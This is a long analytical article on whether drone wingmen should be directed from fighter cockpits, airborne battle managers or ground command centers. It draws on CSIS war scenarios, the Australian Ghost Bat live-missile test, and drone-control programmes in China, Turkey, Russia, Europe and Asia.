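By the time the drones take off, the center has chosen their target, weapons and timing, and it knows which other aircraft will be nearby. A fighter pilot controlling them would mostly be passing on the center's decisions. The pilot would also have to fly close enough to the bridge to stay in contact with the drones, which would put a person at risk for little benefit.

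CSIS thinks attacks on supply lines "naturally lend themselves" to control from a command center. In one of its examples, an army battery and a navy destroyer fire cruise missiles at an important target, and the center sends drones to protect the missiles from enemy fighters. A crewed fighter could lead those drones, but the center is already coordinating the army and navy launches, so it can time the escort better. Defense against incoming missiles and drones also suits a command center, because the officer in charge has to coordinate ground-based missiles, warships and aircraft over a large area, and a pilot sees only part of it.

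These planned missions can make up a large share of an air war. CSIS counts about 38,000 of the 40,000 strike sorties in the 1991 Gulf War as attacks of this general kind, against enemy forces and supplies away from the front line. If drones took over even part of that work, ground controllers would have many missions to direct.

However, the first American drone wingmen carry air-to-air missiles, and CSIS favors control from the cockpit for fighter sweeps and attacks on air defenses, because those missions change so quickly. It also favors the cockpit when aircraft search an area for moving targets, such as trucks that have left their last known position. The argument from planning is therefore stronger for later drones with bombs than for the drones now in production, except when the current drones defend friendly territory. CSIS also reached its conclusions by reasoning through an imaginary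 war, not by testing the two kinds of control, and it asked the air force to compare them in war games and exercises.

### How many people it takes

Controlling drones from the cockpit doesn't require the air force to hire more people, but it limits the number of drones in use to what the pilots of airborne fighters can direct. Those pilots take years to train, and the air force needs them to fly fighters. If each F-22 pilot directed two of the 500 drones planned for 2032, using all 500 at once would take 250 F-22s, which is more than the air force owns. F-35s and F-47s are supposed to share the work later, but each drone would still need a fighter in the air to direct it.

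Ground controllers wouldn't have to learn to fly a fighter, so their training could be shorter and cheaper. The savings would depend on how much they need to know. A controller who sends drones to patrol an empty stretch of sea may need little knowledge of fighter tactics, but one who directs them in an air battle may need almost as much as a pilot. The air force could lose some of the savings if it filled the ground posts with experienced fighter pilots.

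The Reaper shows that ground control does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has followed the staffing problem for years. According to GAO's *Air Force*, the service set a minimum in November 2015 of ten crews for each combat line, which is roughly one around-the-clock patrol. Each crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, so a line needs at least 20 people, not counting intelligence staff or anyone at the runway.

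Even with that rule, the air force didn't have enough pilots and sensor operators to meet its own targets, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). GAO also reported that shift work and the intensity of operations were taking a toll on the crews. Working in shifts lets a unit keep a drone in the air 24 hours a day, but it requires some crew members to work nights.

Most of the possible savings come from the drone's software. Suppose the air force still needed ten people per seat, but one person in a single seat could supervise four drones. Ten controllers could then keep four drones on patrol around the clock, or two and a half people per drone instead of the Reaper's 20. The figure of four is only an assumption, and analysts and maintainers would add to the total. If each drone needed one controller's full attention, the number of controllers would rise to ten per drone, still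 half the Reaper's.

A pilot could use the same software, so the software alone doesn't favor control from the ground. But a ground command center can use people who could never fly an F-22 in combat, including many who are medically unfit for it or do not want to.

### Will the generals interfere?

Central control makes it easier for senior officers to meddle. King writes that the data on a Reaper crew's screens goes up the chain of command, where commanders sometimes review it in real time. He presents this as a strength, since a quick decision can save lives. But a general who can see what the controller sees may start giving orders in the controller's place. The general doesn't know what the controller has already tried, and the target moves while they talk. If this happens often, controllers learn to ask before they act, which slows every decision.

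American officers have long worried about too much central control. CSIS quotes the army's main operations manual from 1986, which warned that "over centralization slows action and leads to inertia". CSIS also cautions that central control without tactical flexibility can make a force brittle.

Defenders of ground control can fairly reply that air force doctrine already lets a commander set a ground team's goal and limits and then leave the team alone. Putting the controls in the cockpit also doesn't remove the temptation to interfere, because a general can still call an F-22 pilot on the radio.

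Too little central control also causes problems. According to CSIS, the air force, navy and Marine Corps ran their air operations under divided command in the Korean War, and rivalry and poor communication hampered them. Attempts to fix this led to the single air commander and the daily tasking order. Pilots may see a commander who takes drones from their flight to save a tanker as a meddler, but the system is meant to let commanders make that kind of decision.

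The reply is less convincing about how people behave under pressure. A general can interrupt a controller three desks away much more easily than a pilot in a dogfight, and written limits don't stop a general who can change them. The air force could reduce this risk by putting controllers at small posts away from headquarters, as it did at Edwards. They would have more freedom but would see less of the theater unless headquarters shared its picture with them, and that wide view was one of the main reasons for controlling the drones from the ground.

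## The case for passing control between cockpit, battle manager and ground

An air force could change who controls its drones as the job changes, even during a flight. A fighter pilot could direct them in an air battle, and a command center could direct them against a bridge. The 2024 CSIS paper *Cockpit or Command Center* is the fullest statement of this position. Benjamin Jensen, a professor at the Marine Corps University, wrote it with three colonels: Christopher Koeltzow and Allen Agnes of the air force and Eric Williams of the Marine Corps.

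Their paper reasons from missions and doctrine. Some of the best flight evidence comes from tests with an air battle manager in control.

### Responsiveness and effectiveness

CSIS builds its argument on a tradeoff between two things a commander wants from drones. Tactical responsiveness is their ability to adapt quickly when a fight changes. Operational effectiveness is what they contribute to the whole campaign, which depends on concentrating enough aircraft on the objectives that matter most. ("Operational" is the military's word for the level of war between a single battle and the war as a whole.)

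A pilot who turns a drone within seconds to follow an enemy fighter is using its responsiveness, while a headquarters that sends it away to save a distant tanker, as in the invented sortie, seeks effectiveness.

CSIS therefore wants the choice of controller to depend on the mission. If the mission will need sudden changes, the mission leader should direct the drones, using fast radio links and software that a busy pilot can manage. If success depends on many units following one plan, a command center should direct them.

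### Three campaigns in an imaginary war

CSIS sorts the missions by imagining a war in the year "20XX". A coalition that includes the United States is defending a country whose neighbor is trying to annex part of it. After thirty days the armies face each other along a front line, and neither side controls the air. The coalition's staff is comparing three options for its next air campaign.

One campaign would try to win control of the air through fighter sweeps and attacks on enemy air defenses. For these fast-changing missions, CSIS assigns control of the drones to the cockpit. In its example, two F-35s each lead four drones with a mix of missiles and jammers, and the flight leader finds more enemy aircraft than she expected. She sends the drones to jam and harass them while the F-35s pull back and talk to a radar aircraft or the command center. She has no time to plan for eight drones,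 so she picks from missions that planners prepared beforehand.

The coalition also has to defend its bases and troops against attack from the air. CSIS proposes running that defense from a radar aircraft or a ground command center, because aircraft play only a supporting role, as they did when Iran fired on Israel in April 2024. Without a coordinator, two defenders may fire at the same incoming missile while another gets through.

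An interdiction campaign, by contrast, would attack the enemy's supplies. A command center would run the planned attacks, like the one on the bridge in the earlier example, but CSIS assigns armed searches for trucks and other mobile targets to the cockpit. American doctrine calls these searches strike coordination and reconnaissance. The leader guides successive groups of attackers onto targets in a set area. CSIS pictures an F-15 or F-35 leading ten drones.

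The last campaign would help ground troops break through the front line. In close air support, bombs fall near friendly soldiers, so whoever directs the attack has to know where they are at that moment. CSIS describes enemy troops breaking out of a beach landing site to seize an airport, with artillery and air defenses moving up behind them. A joint terminal attack controller with the defending troops could take control of the drones and send them against the advancing columns.

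In its paper, CSIS calls the ground controller "a kind of cockpit", so "cockpit" comes to mean the person closest to the fight, whether or not that person is in an aircraft.

### Taking drones away from a flight

The hardest case for CSIS is a mission that changes while the drones are in the air. Its example resembles the invented sortie. A command center overrides the day's tasking order and pulls drones from F-35s on a fighter sweep because a squadron of enemy fighters is about to overwhelm the defenders of a tanker or radar aircraft. The F-35s continue the sweep "at greater risk than originally planned".

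CSIS doesn't spell out that risk, but its other example helps show it. The flight leader who met too many enemy aircraft got out of trouble because she had eight drones to put between herself and them. If the center had taken those drones an hour earlier, the two F-35s would have had to fight or run with only their own missiles and jammers. The paper also doesn't discuss whether a flight leader could refuse to give up the drones, or call off the sweep after losing them.

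The trade may still be worthwhile, because fighters that lose their tanker can run out of fuel before reaching home, and a radar aircraft carries a large crew.

Distance limits how often the center could do this. A drone flying at 500 miles an hour needs 36 minutes to cover 300 miles. If the enemy fighters are only 150 miles from the tanker, the drones will arrive too late, and the F-35s will have given them up without helping the tanker. The center would need early warning, and the drones would need enough fuel left to get there and fight.

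A pilot who knows that the drones may leave at any moment has to plan for a fight without them, even on days when nobody takes them, and may take fewer chances or ask for more fighters. The commander could reduce this problem with a simple rule, such as a promise not to remove drones from a flight that is already within missile range of the enemy, but the center would then sometimes have to leave a tanker without help.

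### How much weight the scenarios can bear

CSIS tells each campaign as a short story, without counting the aircraft lost or comparing what would have happened under a different controller. It states that ten fighters with a hundred drones would be more effective than one fighter with two, but does not model how ten pilots would manage a hundred drones. The war games CSIS calls for could fill that gap. It also calls for trials of cockpit controls in Red Flag, the air force's large combat exercise, where pilots would be under something like the stress of war.

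The imaginary war favors the command center by assuming that all sides can still support their forces from space and through computer networks. A distant controller depends on satellites and networks, and so does a plan to move drones between controllers who are far apart. If an enemy cut those links, many drones would be left with whichever controller was nearby, regardless of what the mission called for.

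CSIS also assigns a controller to each mission, although one flight can include several missions. If a command center sends four drones to bomb a supply depot and they find that the trucks have left, the planned attack becomes an armed search, which CSIS would give to a pilot. But the center had good reasons not to send a pilot, and there may be no fighter within reach. In that case, the center would have to run the search itself or bring the drones home.

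Better software could weaken the tradeoff. CSIS wants drones that can react to a changing fight on their own, within limits a person has set. As drones get better at this, their responsiveness will depend less on having a pilot nearby, and a command center could handle more missions.

Sharing control costs more than picking one kind of controller because the air force would have to put drone controls in fighters, radar aircraft and ground posts, and train people in all of them. An F-22 pilot who directs drones only on some missions would also get less practice than a controller who does it every day. But the enemy couldn't disable the drones by attacking only one kind of controller.

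The CSIS scheme is most convincing at the extremes. Few people would want a distant headquarters to direct a dogfight, or a fighter pilot to coordinate a region's missile defenses. For the many missions in between, the scheme is a good list of what to test.

### The battle manager's seat

Brown (2025), in the air force article *Air Battle Managers, DAF BATTLE NETWORK, a lethal combo*, compares air battle managers to an "offensive coordinator", the football coach who plans a team's attacks. The managers train in increasingly difficult simulations to learn what to deal with first, which someone controlling several drones also needs to know.

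Directing drones would still be a new skill for battle managers. A fighter pilot can question or quietly correct a battle manager's poor instruction, but a drone's software may carry it out as given. A battle manager directing drones therefore has to be more exact and notice mistakes that a pilot would have caught.

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa tried the idea in 2024 in flights over Iowa. *Skunk Works Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (Lockheed Martin, 2024) describes a battle manager in an L-39 Albatros, a small jet trainer, who used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-flown L-29 Delfins, which are older trainers. The university's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) says the L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets. The sensors and weapons were simulated.

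*Airborne Battle Management Demonstrated with AI-Controlled Aircraft* (Wylie, 2024) describes a test of AI-controlled L-29 jets, the third of its type and the first in which a live battle manager oversaw the AI. The battle manager chose which enemy each jet should attack. The AI worked out how to fly the attack and sent its commands straight to the jets' autopilots.

The flights show that one person can direct two aircraft this way when the weapons are imaginary and the enemy is part of the test. They show less about directing them from a real radar aircraft such as the E-7, because the battle manager in the two-seat L-39 was in much the same position as a fighter's second crew member, without the long-range radar or the colleagues that an E-7 crew has.

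### The Australian missile shot

Australia has tested drone control from a real radar aircraft, the E-7A Wedgetail. The drone was the MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia and first flew in 2021. In a trial over the Woomera range in South Australia, one operator aboard the E-7A took control of two Ghost Bats and sent them against an airborne target, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025). The E-7A also controlled a third, simulated Ghost Bat (Boeing, 2025).

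On December 8, 2025, the Australians added a live missile. A Ghost Bat, an E-7A and a two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter took off from separate places. Boeing (2025) says that once they were airborne, an operator in the E-7A took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, which meant overseeing its safety and the attack. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the Ghost Bat and used its own sensors to identify and track the target, a small jet-powered drone. All three aircraft shared the targeting data. The Ghost Bat moved into position, received permission from the E-7A to attack, and destroyed the target with an AIM-120 missile.

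Engagement authority therefore lay with the E-7A, even though the fighter was closer and had found the target. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the head of the Australian air force, confirmed this the next day, saying that the E-7's custodian "provided the command authorities for the MQ-28 to deploy, engage and fire" (Australian Department of Defence, *Press Conference, Sydney*, 2025). The department's own account also describes the drone as a loyal wingman to the E-7A (Australian Department of Defence, 2025).

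In this test, the fighter pilot flew beside the drone while somebody else told it to shoot. That is unusual, because the fighters or bombers flying with such drones are normally supposed to be their main controllers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*.

The E-7A had custody of the drone from soon after takeoff until the shot. Chappell described the fighter handing off the target, but neither he nor Boeing mentioned it handing off the drone. The test therefore supports having one controller keep the drone while other aircraft supply information. It doesn't prove that a drone can pass from a fighter to a battle manager in the middle of a fight. Keeping one controller is simpler and avoids a risky handover during the attack, but it leaves open how much responsibility the fighter crew has for a target it identified and somebody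 else approved.

This is the best public evidence for control by a battle manager. The F-22 pilots who directed drones in 2025 and 2026 practiced attacks without live missiles, while the Australians destroyed a target drone. But that was a single planned shot. According to the magazine, neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the Ghost Bat could have found and tracked the target by itself. If it couldn't, an E-7A with drones would still have needed a fighter nearby.

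An E-7A is also an attractive target. It is a converted airliner with a powerful radar that an enemy can detect from far away, and enemy fighters go after this kind of aircraft in the CSIS example. If its crew has to retreat, the drones may soon be out of radio range, and someone else will need to take control of them.

The Ghost Bat's range of jobs is growing too. Navy Times' *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat drops its first bomb in strike test* (2026) reported the test on December 1. A Ghost Bat that carries bombs could fly both the planned attacks that CSIS would give to a command center and the air battles that CSIS would leave to a pilot.

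### Sharing drones between services

Trevithick and Altman report that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to be able to pass control of their drones back and forth. A Navy pilot could then take over an Air Force drone whose controller had left the area. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy, Air Force Close To Agreement On CCA Operations* describes plans for the Navy and Air Force to share control of the drones that will fly with their future fighters.

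The three services have also agreed on common standards for command and control, communications, autonomy and mission systems, according to Aviation Week's *How the U.S. Services Are Teaming For Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. A transfer of control could fail in any of these areas. If a navy pilot wants to send an air force drone on patrol, the pilot's radio has to connect with the drone's, and the drone has to accept the pilot as its new controller and stop taking orders from the old one. The drone's software has to interpret the order to patrol as the pilot intends. The pilot then needs to be able to read the drone's sensor data and know how much fuel and how many missiles it has left.

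Part of the case for passing control is financial. Adm. Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said in April 2026 that the Navy and Marine Corps should not build "two versions of the same autonomous future", DefenseScoop reports. Gen. Eric Smith, the head of the Marine Corps, agreed, saying that neither the defense industry nor the budget could support both. Savings are a good reason to buy common equipment, but they don't show that passing control of drones during a battle will work.

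Australia and the United States are also preparing to share. Their fighter pilots will be technically able to take turns controlling the same Ghost Bat, a Boeing official says in Aviation Week's *Common Standard Opens Up CCA Sharing Between Australia, U.S.* Chappell went further in September 2025, calling the drone "completely interchangeable" with those of the United States and other partners in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Woomera* (2025). The two air forces got some practice in 2026, when the Ghost Bat took part in Valiant Shield, a large American exercise in the Pacific, with the involvement of the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit.

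Even with common software, a commander can refuse to lend a drone. CSIS cites the Battle of Midway in 1942 as a warning. One commander oversaw all the American aircraft, but the land-based and carrier-based forces still fought poorly coordinated campaigns. If the services want to exchange drones in a war, they will have to agree beforehand on who can demand one, who can refuse, and whether the borrower may fire the drone's missiles.

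### Loading the plan before takeoff

The navy has been working on what information a drone should have before anyone directs it in the air. On September 10, 2026, it flew General Atomics' MQ-20 Avenger, which F-22 pilots had directed earlier, alongside simulated aircraft in an exercise called Gray Flag. The navy's planners used their normal mission planning system but added data that the drone's software could read, including the mission's objectives, limits and expected threats. Seapower's *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), a General Atomics press release, says the drone's software adapted the plan as the scenario changed.

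Planners could eventually set much of the mission this way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *General Atomics wins Navy CAMP project for AI-driven mission planning and autonomy* lists rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds" among the things the project covers. For example, the software might recommend an attack only if it puts the probability that an aircraft is hostile above a set threshold. Both the person who chose that threshold the night before and the pilot who approved the shot would have influenced it.

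Changing controllers could be easier if the drone already holds the plan, because the new controller has less to explain and can concentrate on what has changed. The drone would also have a plan to follow while nobody was directing it.

But the navy and General Atomics describe the test differently. The company says the software understood the commander's intent and used "autonomous judgment". In the navy's more modest account, reported in Navy Times' *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning* (2026), staff wrote a plan that told the aircraft what to do and when, sent it over, and watched the aircraft carry it out. Capt. Todd Keith, who runs the navy's program, said this could reduce the burden on operators. If the navy's description is more accurate, a new controller cannot yet count on the software to understand the plan.

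In an earlier navy flight, in December 2025, a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed two BQM-177As, small jets that the navy normally uses as targets, to defend patrol areas against a simulated enemy. The jets responded as ordered, according to NAVAIR (2026), the navy's aviation command. The test used the same government standard that the air force has adopted for its drones. This is useful groundwork for sharing control, but neither navy test passed a drone from one service to another.

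### Emerald Flag

The first large exercise for the air force's new drones, Emerald Flag, could provide better evidence. The exercise, which the 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has led since 2020, focuses on the networks that connect aircraft with one another and with command posts. Other services regularly take part, so it would be a natural place to try passing control of a drone between them.

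According to Trevithick and Altman, Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett said in September that the December 2026 exercise would include the first live test of an "end-to-end chain" with the drones. In military usage, such a chain runs from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The Australians completed most of one with three aircraft, including a single drone. In a larger exercise with many aircraft, a controller can lose track of which drone is doing what.

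The air force had released no results by December 5. The most useful results for the argument over shared control would show whether any drone changed controllers during a mission, how long the change took, and whether the new controller understood what the drone was doing. Data on how often a pilot wanted a drone that somebody else was using would be equally useful.

Outsiders may never find out, because the air force won't discuss its plans for the exercise or the results it hopes for. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that it would release only "limited details" afterward.

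## What air forces outside the United States are choosing

Since 2022, Chinese state television has promoted a plan to control drones from the back seat of a stealth fighter. However, operators control China's best publicly documented stealth drone from a cabin on the ground. Several other countries also have not flown everything they have announced.

### The back seat of the J-20

The J-20, China's main stealth fighter, has one seat in its original version and two in the newer J-20S. In 2022 the state broadcaster CCTV showed an animation of a two-seat J-20 leading stealth drones on a strike, according to the South China Morning Post's *Drones to become ‘loyal wingmen’ for China’s advanced J-20 stealth fighter jets*. Wei Dongxu, a defense expert in Beijing, told CCTV that the person in the back seat would order the drones to attack so that the pilot could concentrate on flying.

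Janes reports that the manufacturer, AVIC, later promoted the J-20S as an aircraft for tactical command and control. On September 3, 2025, a J-20S led a formation over a military parade in Beijing. *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power* (Aita, 2025), a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes a plan in which artificial intelligence would help the rear crew member process information and direct several drones at once. The drones would enter the most dangerous airspace while the J-20S stayed far behind.

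The rear-seat operator's job has grown since Wei described it. In November 2026, CCTV commentator Wang Mingliang said the operator could also assign targets and coordinate several aircraft (Li, 2026, *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*). This would make the operator partly a battle manager, in a fighter with a much smaller crew than a radar aircraft.

All of this comes from state media, the manufacturer and people interpreting their material. China has published nothing about the J-20S as specific as the US Air Force's account of its October 2026 F-22 test.

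### The GJ-11's command cabin

The GJ-11 is a tailless stealth drone that carries bombs inside its body. An air force film in November 2025 revealed that it had entered service and showed it flying with a J-20 and a J-16D, a jet that jams enemy radar. In the film, a J-20 pilot reports "already collaborating with Xuanlong", the drone's code name. Asia Times notes that the fighter appeared to be a single-seat J-20. It is unclear from the pilot's words whether the pilot was giving the drone orders or the two aircraft were only exchanging data.

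China released more footage a year later, shortly before its air force's 77th anniversary, according to Satam's *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV* (2026). This time, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026), CCTV described the controllers, who manage the whole flight from a command cabin. Their training sessions typically last more than six hours. If a mission requires it, a transport aircraft can carry the entire cabin to the front.

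CCTV also said the controllers issue instructions to manage the drone's attitude, the angle of its nose and wings. That suggests closer control than an American order to "patrol here", though a television report may have used "attitude" loosely.

Two of the GJ-11's operators finished their conversion training in five months and helped hit the target with the first shot of the drone's first live-fire strike. The short course supports the argument that ground controllers are quicker to train than fighter pilots. But conversion training usually teaches people to use a new type of aircraft after they have learned the basics, so their full training may have taken longer than five months. The strike is modest evidence, because CCTV didn't describe the target's defenses or say how far away the cabin was.

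CCTV expects the GJ-11 to become a "loyal wingman" for crewed combat aircraft, so the operators in the cabin may soon share control of it with fighter crews. The operators could handle the long trip to the battle and let a fighter crew direct the drone near the target, but China hasn't said it plans to do this.

### Chinese wingmen still in development

The FH-97A is closer to the American idea of a drone wingman. According to CSIS, China unveiled it in 2022 as a drone that would fly with fighters such as the J-20. Aita says a crewed aircraft would control it remotely, and that its possible jobs include scouting, jamming and acting as a decoy. It could also carry small munitions that circle over an area before attacking.

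A redesigned drone appeared at the 2025 parade instead of the FH-97A that Aita had expected. Its air intake was on top, which made it look more like the American YFQ-42. Chinese officials had said that all the equipment on show was in active service, so Aita thought the new drone was probably already in mass production and might reach units before its American counterparts.

Later Chinese comments make that less likely. In November 2026 the military analyst Song Zhongping described two ways for crewed aircraft and drones to work together, according to Global Times' *PLA’s drone family expands as state media details GJ-11’s combat capability* (2026). In the first, the crewed aircraft directs drones to scout and attack targets farther away. The second requires drones with AI advanced enough to accompany fighters in air combat. Song said these drones were still in development and "not yet a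 reality".

Two weeks later, two unnamed stealth drones appeared at the site of the Zhuhai airshow. Liang (2026), in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*, reports that one had been in the 2025 parade and that CCTV's footage suggested, at most, that it could serve as a wingman. China may be keeping the drone's role secret, but that doesn't explain why Song said that true wingmen don't exist yet.

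### What Chinese military writers want from a controller

Writers in Chinese technical journals worry that China's autonomous weapons may respond badly to unfamiliar situations, according to *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025), a study by CNA, an American research organization. They see teamwork with crewed fighters as a remedy, because people bring experience, intuition and initiative. A ground controller has those qualities too, so the argument supports human control in general, and supports control from the cockpit only if the person also needs to be close to the fight.

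Chinese researchers have also tried the idea in simulations. In an August 2025 report for the research organization RAND, Shanshan Mei described simulated missions in which a J-20 or an older, two-seat J-16 led as many as sixteen drones, Asia Times reports. The drones jammed, attacked or scouted enemy air defenses in a wider scenario of a Chinese landing on Taiwan. The researchers set the number of drones themselves, so the simulations don't show how many a real crew could manage.

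Radar aircraft have a smaller part in these plans. Aita writes that the J-20S connects to ground radars and to China's BeiDou satellites, and Li says J-20s operate alongside the KJ series of radar aircraft. Those connections could give the person in the back seat a much wider view of the battle. But neither account describes a radar aircraft's crew being in charge of the drones, whereas Australia had an operator in an E-7A authorize a Ghost Bat's missile shot.

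### Turkey's drone and an Italian jet

Turkey is further along with a fighter-like drone than most countries. *Turkish Kizilelma Fighter Drone Declared Operational* (Newdick, 2026) reported on November 24, 2026, that the first three Kizilelmas had entered the inventory of the Turkish security forces. Baykar, the manufacturer, says the drone has flown about 600 test and training sorties. The Kizilelma has also shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile.

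Baykar made its name with slower drones that crews control from ground consoles, and its Kizilelma also has ground stations. In June 2026 the company and its Italian partner, Leonardo, announced that they had tried controlling the drone from another aircraft. The Kizilelma autonomously taxied, took off and connected by radio to a Leonardo M-346, according to Kington (2026), in *Leonardo, Baykar tout in-flight control of Kizilelma drone*. Satam (2026), in *Leonardo’s M-346 Controls Baykar’s Kizilelma UCAV in Loyal Wingman Trials*, reports that the M-346 then sent it a series of commands.

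The M-346 is a two-seat trainer, and its light fighter version, the M-346F, keeps the second seat. The companies gave more details of the trial, part of a project called K-SWARM, at the Farnborough airshow in July (D'Urso, 2026, *Leonardo and Baykar Share Details of K-SWARM Test*). The drone took off before it joined the jet, so the trial is an example of bringing in an airborne controller partway through a flight.

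It is weaker evidence of who will direct Turkey's drones in a war, because the Turkish air force's main fighter is the F-16 and it doesn't fly the M-346. Leonardo and Baykar also have a commercial interest, since they plan to build Baykar's drones in Italy for European customers. Leonardo could offer those customers both a drone and a jet to control it from.

### Russia's S-70

Russia paired a large stealth drone with a fighter years before the American tests. In September 2019 its defense ministry released video of an S-70 Okhotnik flying with a Su-57, Russia's most advanced fighter. The flight lasted more than half an hour, and the ministry said the drone extended the Su-57's radar coverage.

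The 2019 flight isn't good evidence of cockpit control, because a drone can send radar data to a fighter without taking orders from it. Russian state media later described plans for one Su-57 to direct several S-70s. The Su-57s in service have a single seat, so their pilots would face the same problem as F-22 pilots. Sukhoi's parent company has patented a two-seat version that could act as an airborne command post, which suggests that its engineers see the problem.

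CSIS considers the pairing compelling evidence that Russia is pursuing drone wingmen, but it is much weaker evidence that Russia has a force of them. The public record consists mostly of test flights and the loss of one S-70 over Ukraine in 2024.

### Britain flies its jammers from the ground

The Royal Air Force announced StormShroud, its first drone meant to support fighters, in May 2025. It carries a jammer that confuses enemy radars so that Typhoons and F-35s can get past them. The RAF's 216 Squadron launches and controls the drone from the ground, so fighter pilots benefit from the jamming without having to manage another aircraft.

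Britain chose ground control because of the kind of drone it bought. StormShroud uses the Tekever AR3, a small propeller aircraft far too slow to fly in formation with a jet. It has to be in place before the fighters arrive, when their pilots are still too far away to supervise it easily. Britain's choice therefore supports ground control for slow drones that work to a schedule, but it isn't evidence about who should direct a fast drone in an air battle.

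### German, French and Spanish plans

Germany wants drone wingmen by about 2029. Airbus, which helps build the Eurofighter, showed a full-size model of one in 2024 and said a pilot in a "command fighter" would stay in charge of it. In 2025 Airbus teamed up with the American company Kratos to offer Germany a drone sooner by putting Airbus mission software in the Valkyrie, a jet drone that already flies. The Eurofighter comes in one-seat and two-seat versions, so Germany can try both kinds of cockpit without designing a new aircraft.

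France announced in October 2024 that it would develop a stealth combat drone to accompany an upgraded Rafale fighter from 2033. The drone will draw on the nEUROn, an experimental aircraft that first flew in 2012. The French air force has both one-seat and two-seat Rafales.

Germany, France and Spain also have a joint program, the Future Combat Air System, to develop a fighter with its own drones. CSIS notes that they reached a 3.2-billion-euro agreement for it in December 2022. Dassault, which makes the Rafale, and Airbus spent much of 2025 arguing about who would lead work on the fighter. The plan has always put a crewed fighter at the center of a group of drones. That fighter has not flown yet, so Germany and France will probably learn to direct drones from their existing jets first.

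### India and South Korea want the second seat too

India's state aircraft maker, HAL, has designed its CATS Warrior drone to work with a two-seat version of the Tejas light fighter. A crew member in the back seat would direct the drones. CSIS reported in 2024 that India was on schedule to begin flight tests that year, but in January 2025 HAL was still running the drone's engine on the ground.

In South Korea, KAI builds the new KF-21 fighter in one-seat and two-seat versions and has proposed the two-seater as a drone controller. The airline Korean Air, which also makes aircraft, is developing a stealthy drone that could accompany it. These are manufacturers' plans, which are weaker evidence than a flight. Still, engineers in several countries have responded to the workload in a fighter by proposing a second crew member.

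### What another person in the jet can do

A second crew member can still use a direct radio link and knows what the pilot intends. If the pilot says over the intercom that they are about to turn south, that crew member can move the drone before the turn begins.

The extra person also solves much of the F-22 pilot's workload problem, because someone can keep watching the drone while the pilot dodges a missile. But the controller goes through the same turns as the pilot. In a turn at seven times the force of gravity, the controller's arm weighs seven times as much, which makes it difficult to tap the right part of a touchscreen. Unlike a ground crew, the controller also has no relief shifts or analysts.

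The second seat also leaves less room for fuel. The two-seat F-16D carries about a sixth less internally than the one-seat F-16C because the second cockpit occupies space that had held a fuel tank. An air force has to find and train another person for each jet, and it may lose both people if an enemy shoots the jet down.

An air force with four trained aviators could send four single-seat fighters, with each pilot directing drones, or two two-seat fighters, each with a full-time drone controller. The second option halves the number of crewed fighters and the missiles they carry. It makes sense if a full-time controller uses the drones much more effectively than a busy pilot does, but nobody has published a test that compares the two.

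A mixed formation would cost less, with one two-seater directing the drones for three single-seat fighters. The J-20S led its formation at the Beijing parade, which may point to this arrangement, but a parade is weak evidence of how an air force would fight. The drones would also lose their controller if that one jet went down.

The second seat can also be useful in peacetime, because an instructor can use it to teach new pilots. China is now marketing a two-seat fighter, the J-10CSE, to foreign buyers for both training and combat. Liang (2026) reports in *Two-seat export-oriented J-10CSE fighter debuts at Airshow China* that CCTV presented the jet as suited to both roles, and that an expert said its design might also help it work with drones.

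### Why the United States began with one seat

The United States has no two-seat stealth fighter. It canceled a planned two-seat F-22 in the 1990s to save money and never built a two-seat F-35. F-22 production ended in 2011, so the air force can't order a new two-seat version.

The U.S. Air Force does have two-seat F-15s, but radar can detect them from much farther away than the F-22. The F-22 also specializes in air combat against advanced enemies, which is the first job planned for the drones. Starting with the F-15 would have let a second crew member control the drones while the pilot flew, but the aircraft would have been less able to go where the drones are most useful.

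The air force therefore seems to have chosen the F-22 for the missions it flies and to be relying on software to manage the pilot's workload. It may return to using a second crew member if it later gives drone controls to its F-15s, since the F-15EX, which Boeing still builds, has two cockpits.

### What explains the differences

| Country and drone | Controller's seat | Flown or announced |
|---|---|---|
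| China, future wingmen | Second crew member in a J-20S | Announced; no public record of a J-20S directing a drone |
| China, GJ-11 | Operators in a movable ground cabin | Flown, including a live-fire strike |
| Turkey, Kizilelma | Ground station, or the crew of an Italian M-346 | Both flown; M-346 trial reported in June 2026 |
| Russia, S-70 | Su-57 pilot | Flown together in 2019; control from the cockpit only announced |
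| Britain, StormShroud | Ground squadron | Introduced in 2025 |
| Germany, type undecided | Eurofighter crew | Announced for about 2029 |
| France, stealth combat drone | Rafale crew | Announced for 2033 |
| India, CATS Warrior | Second crew member in a Tejas | Announced |
| South Korea, several designs | Second crew member in a KF-21 | Proposed by the manufacturer |

Most of the choices in the table follow from the fighters a country already has or is building. India and South Korea have new fighters with a second seat, and their manufacturers want to use it for controlling drones. China went further and built a two-seat stealth fighter. The United States has to work with the single-seat stealth fighters it bought before drone wingmen existed.

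Distance probably matters too. Taiwan is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, and a drone at 30,000 feet can stay in a ground antenna's line of sight for more than twice that distance. A Chinese command cabin could therefore direct drones over Taiwan without a satellite. American controllers would have to work from islands within reach of Chinese missiles, or from much farther away through relays that China would try to cut. This gives the United States a stronger reason than China to put the controller in a fighter.

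Satellites affect these choices less than one might expect. A country with few satellites can't easily control drones from a distant headquarters, which should make cockpit control more attractive. But Britain's ground teams can work within direct radio range of the drones, and China plans to control its drones from the cockpit even though it has a large satellite network.

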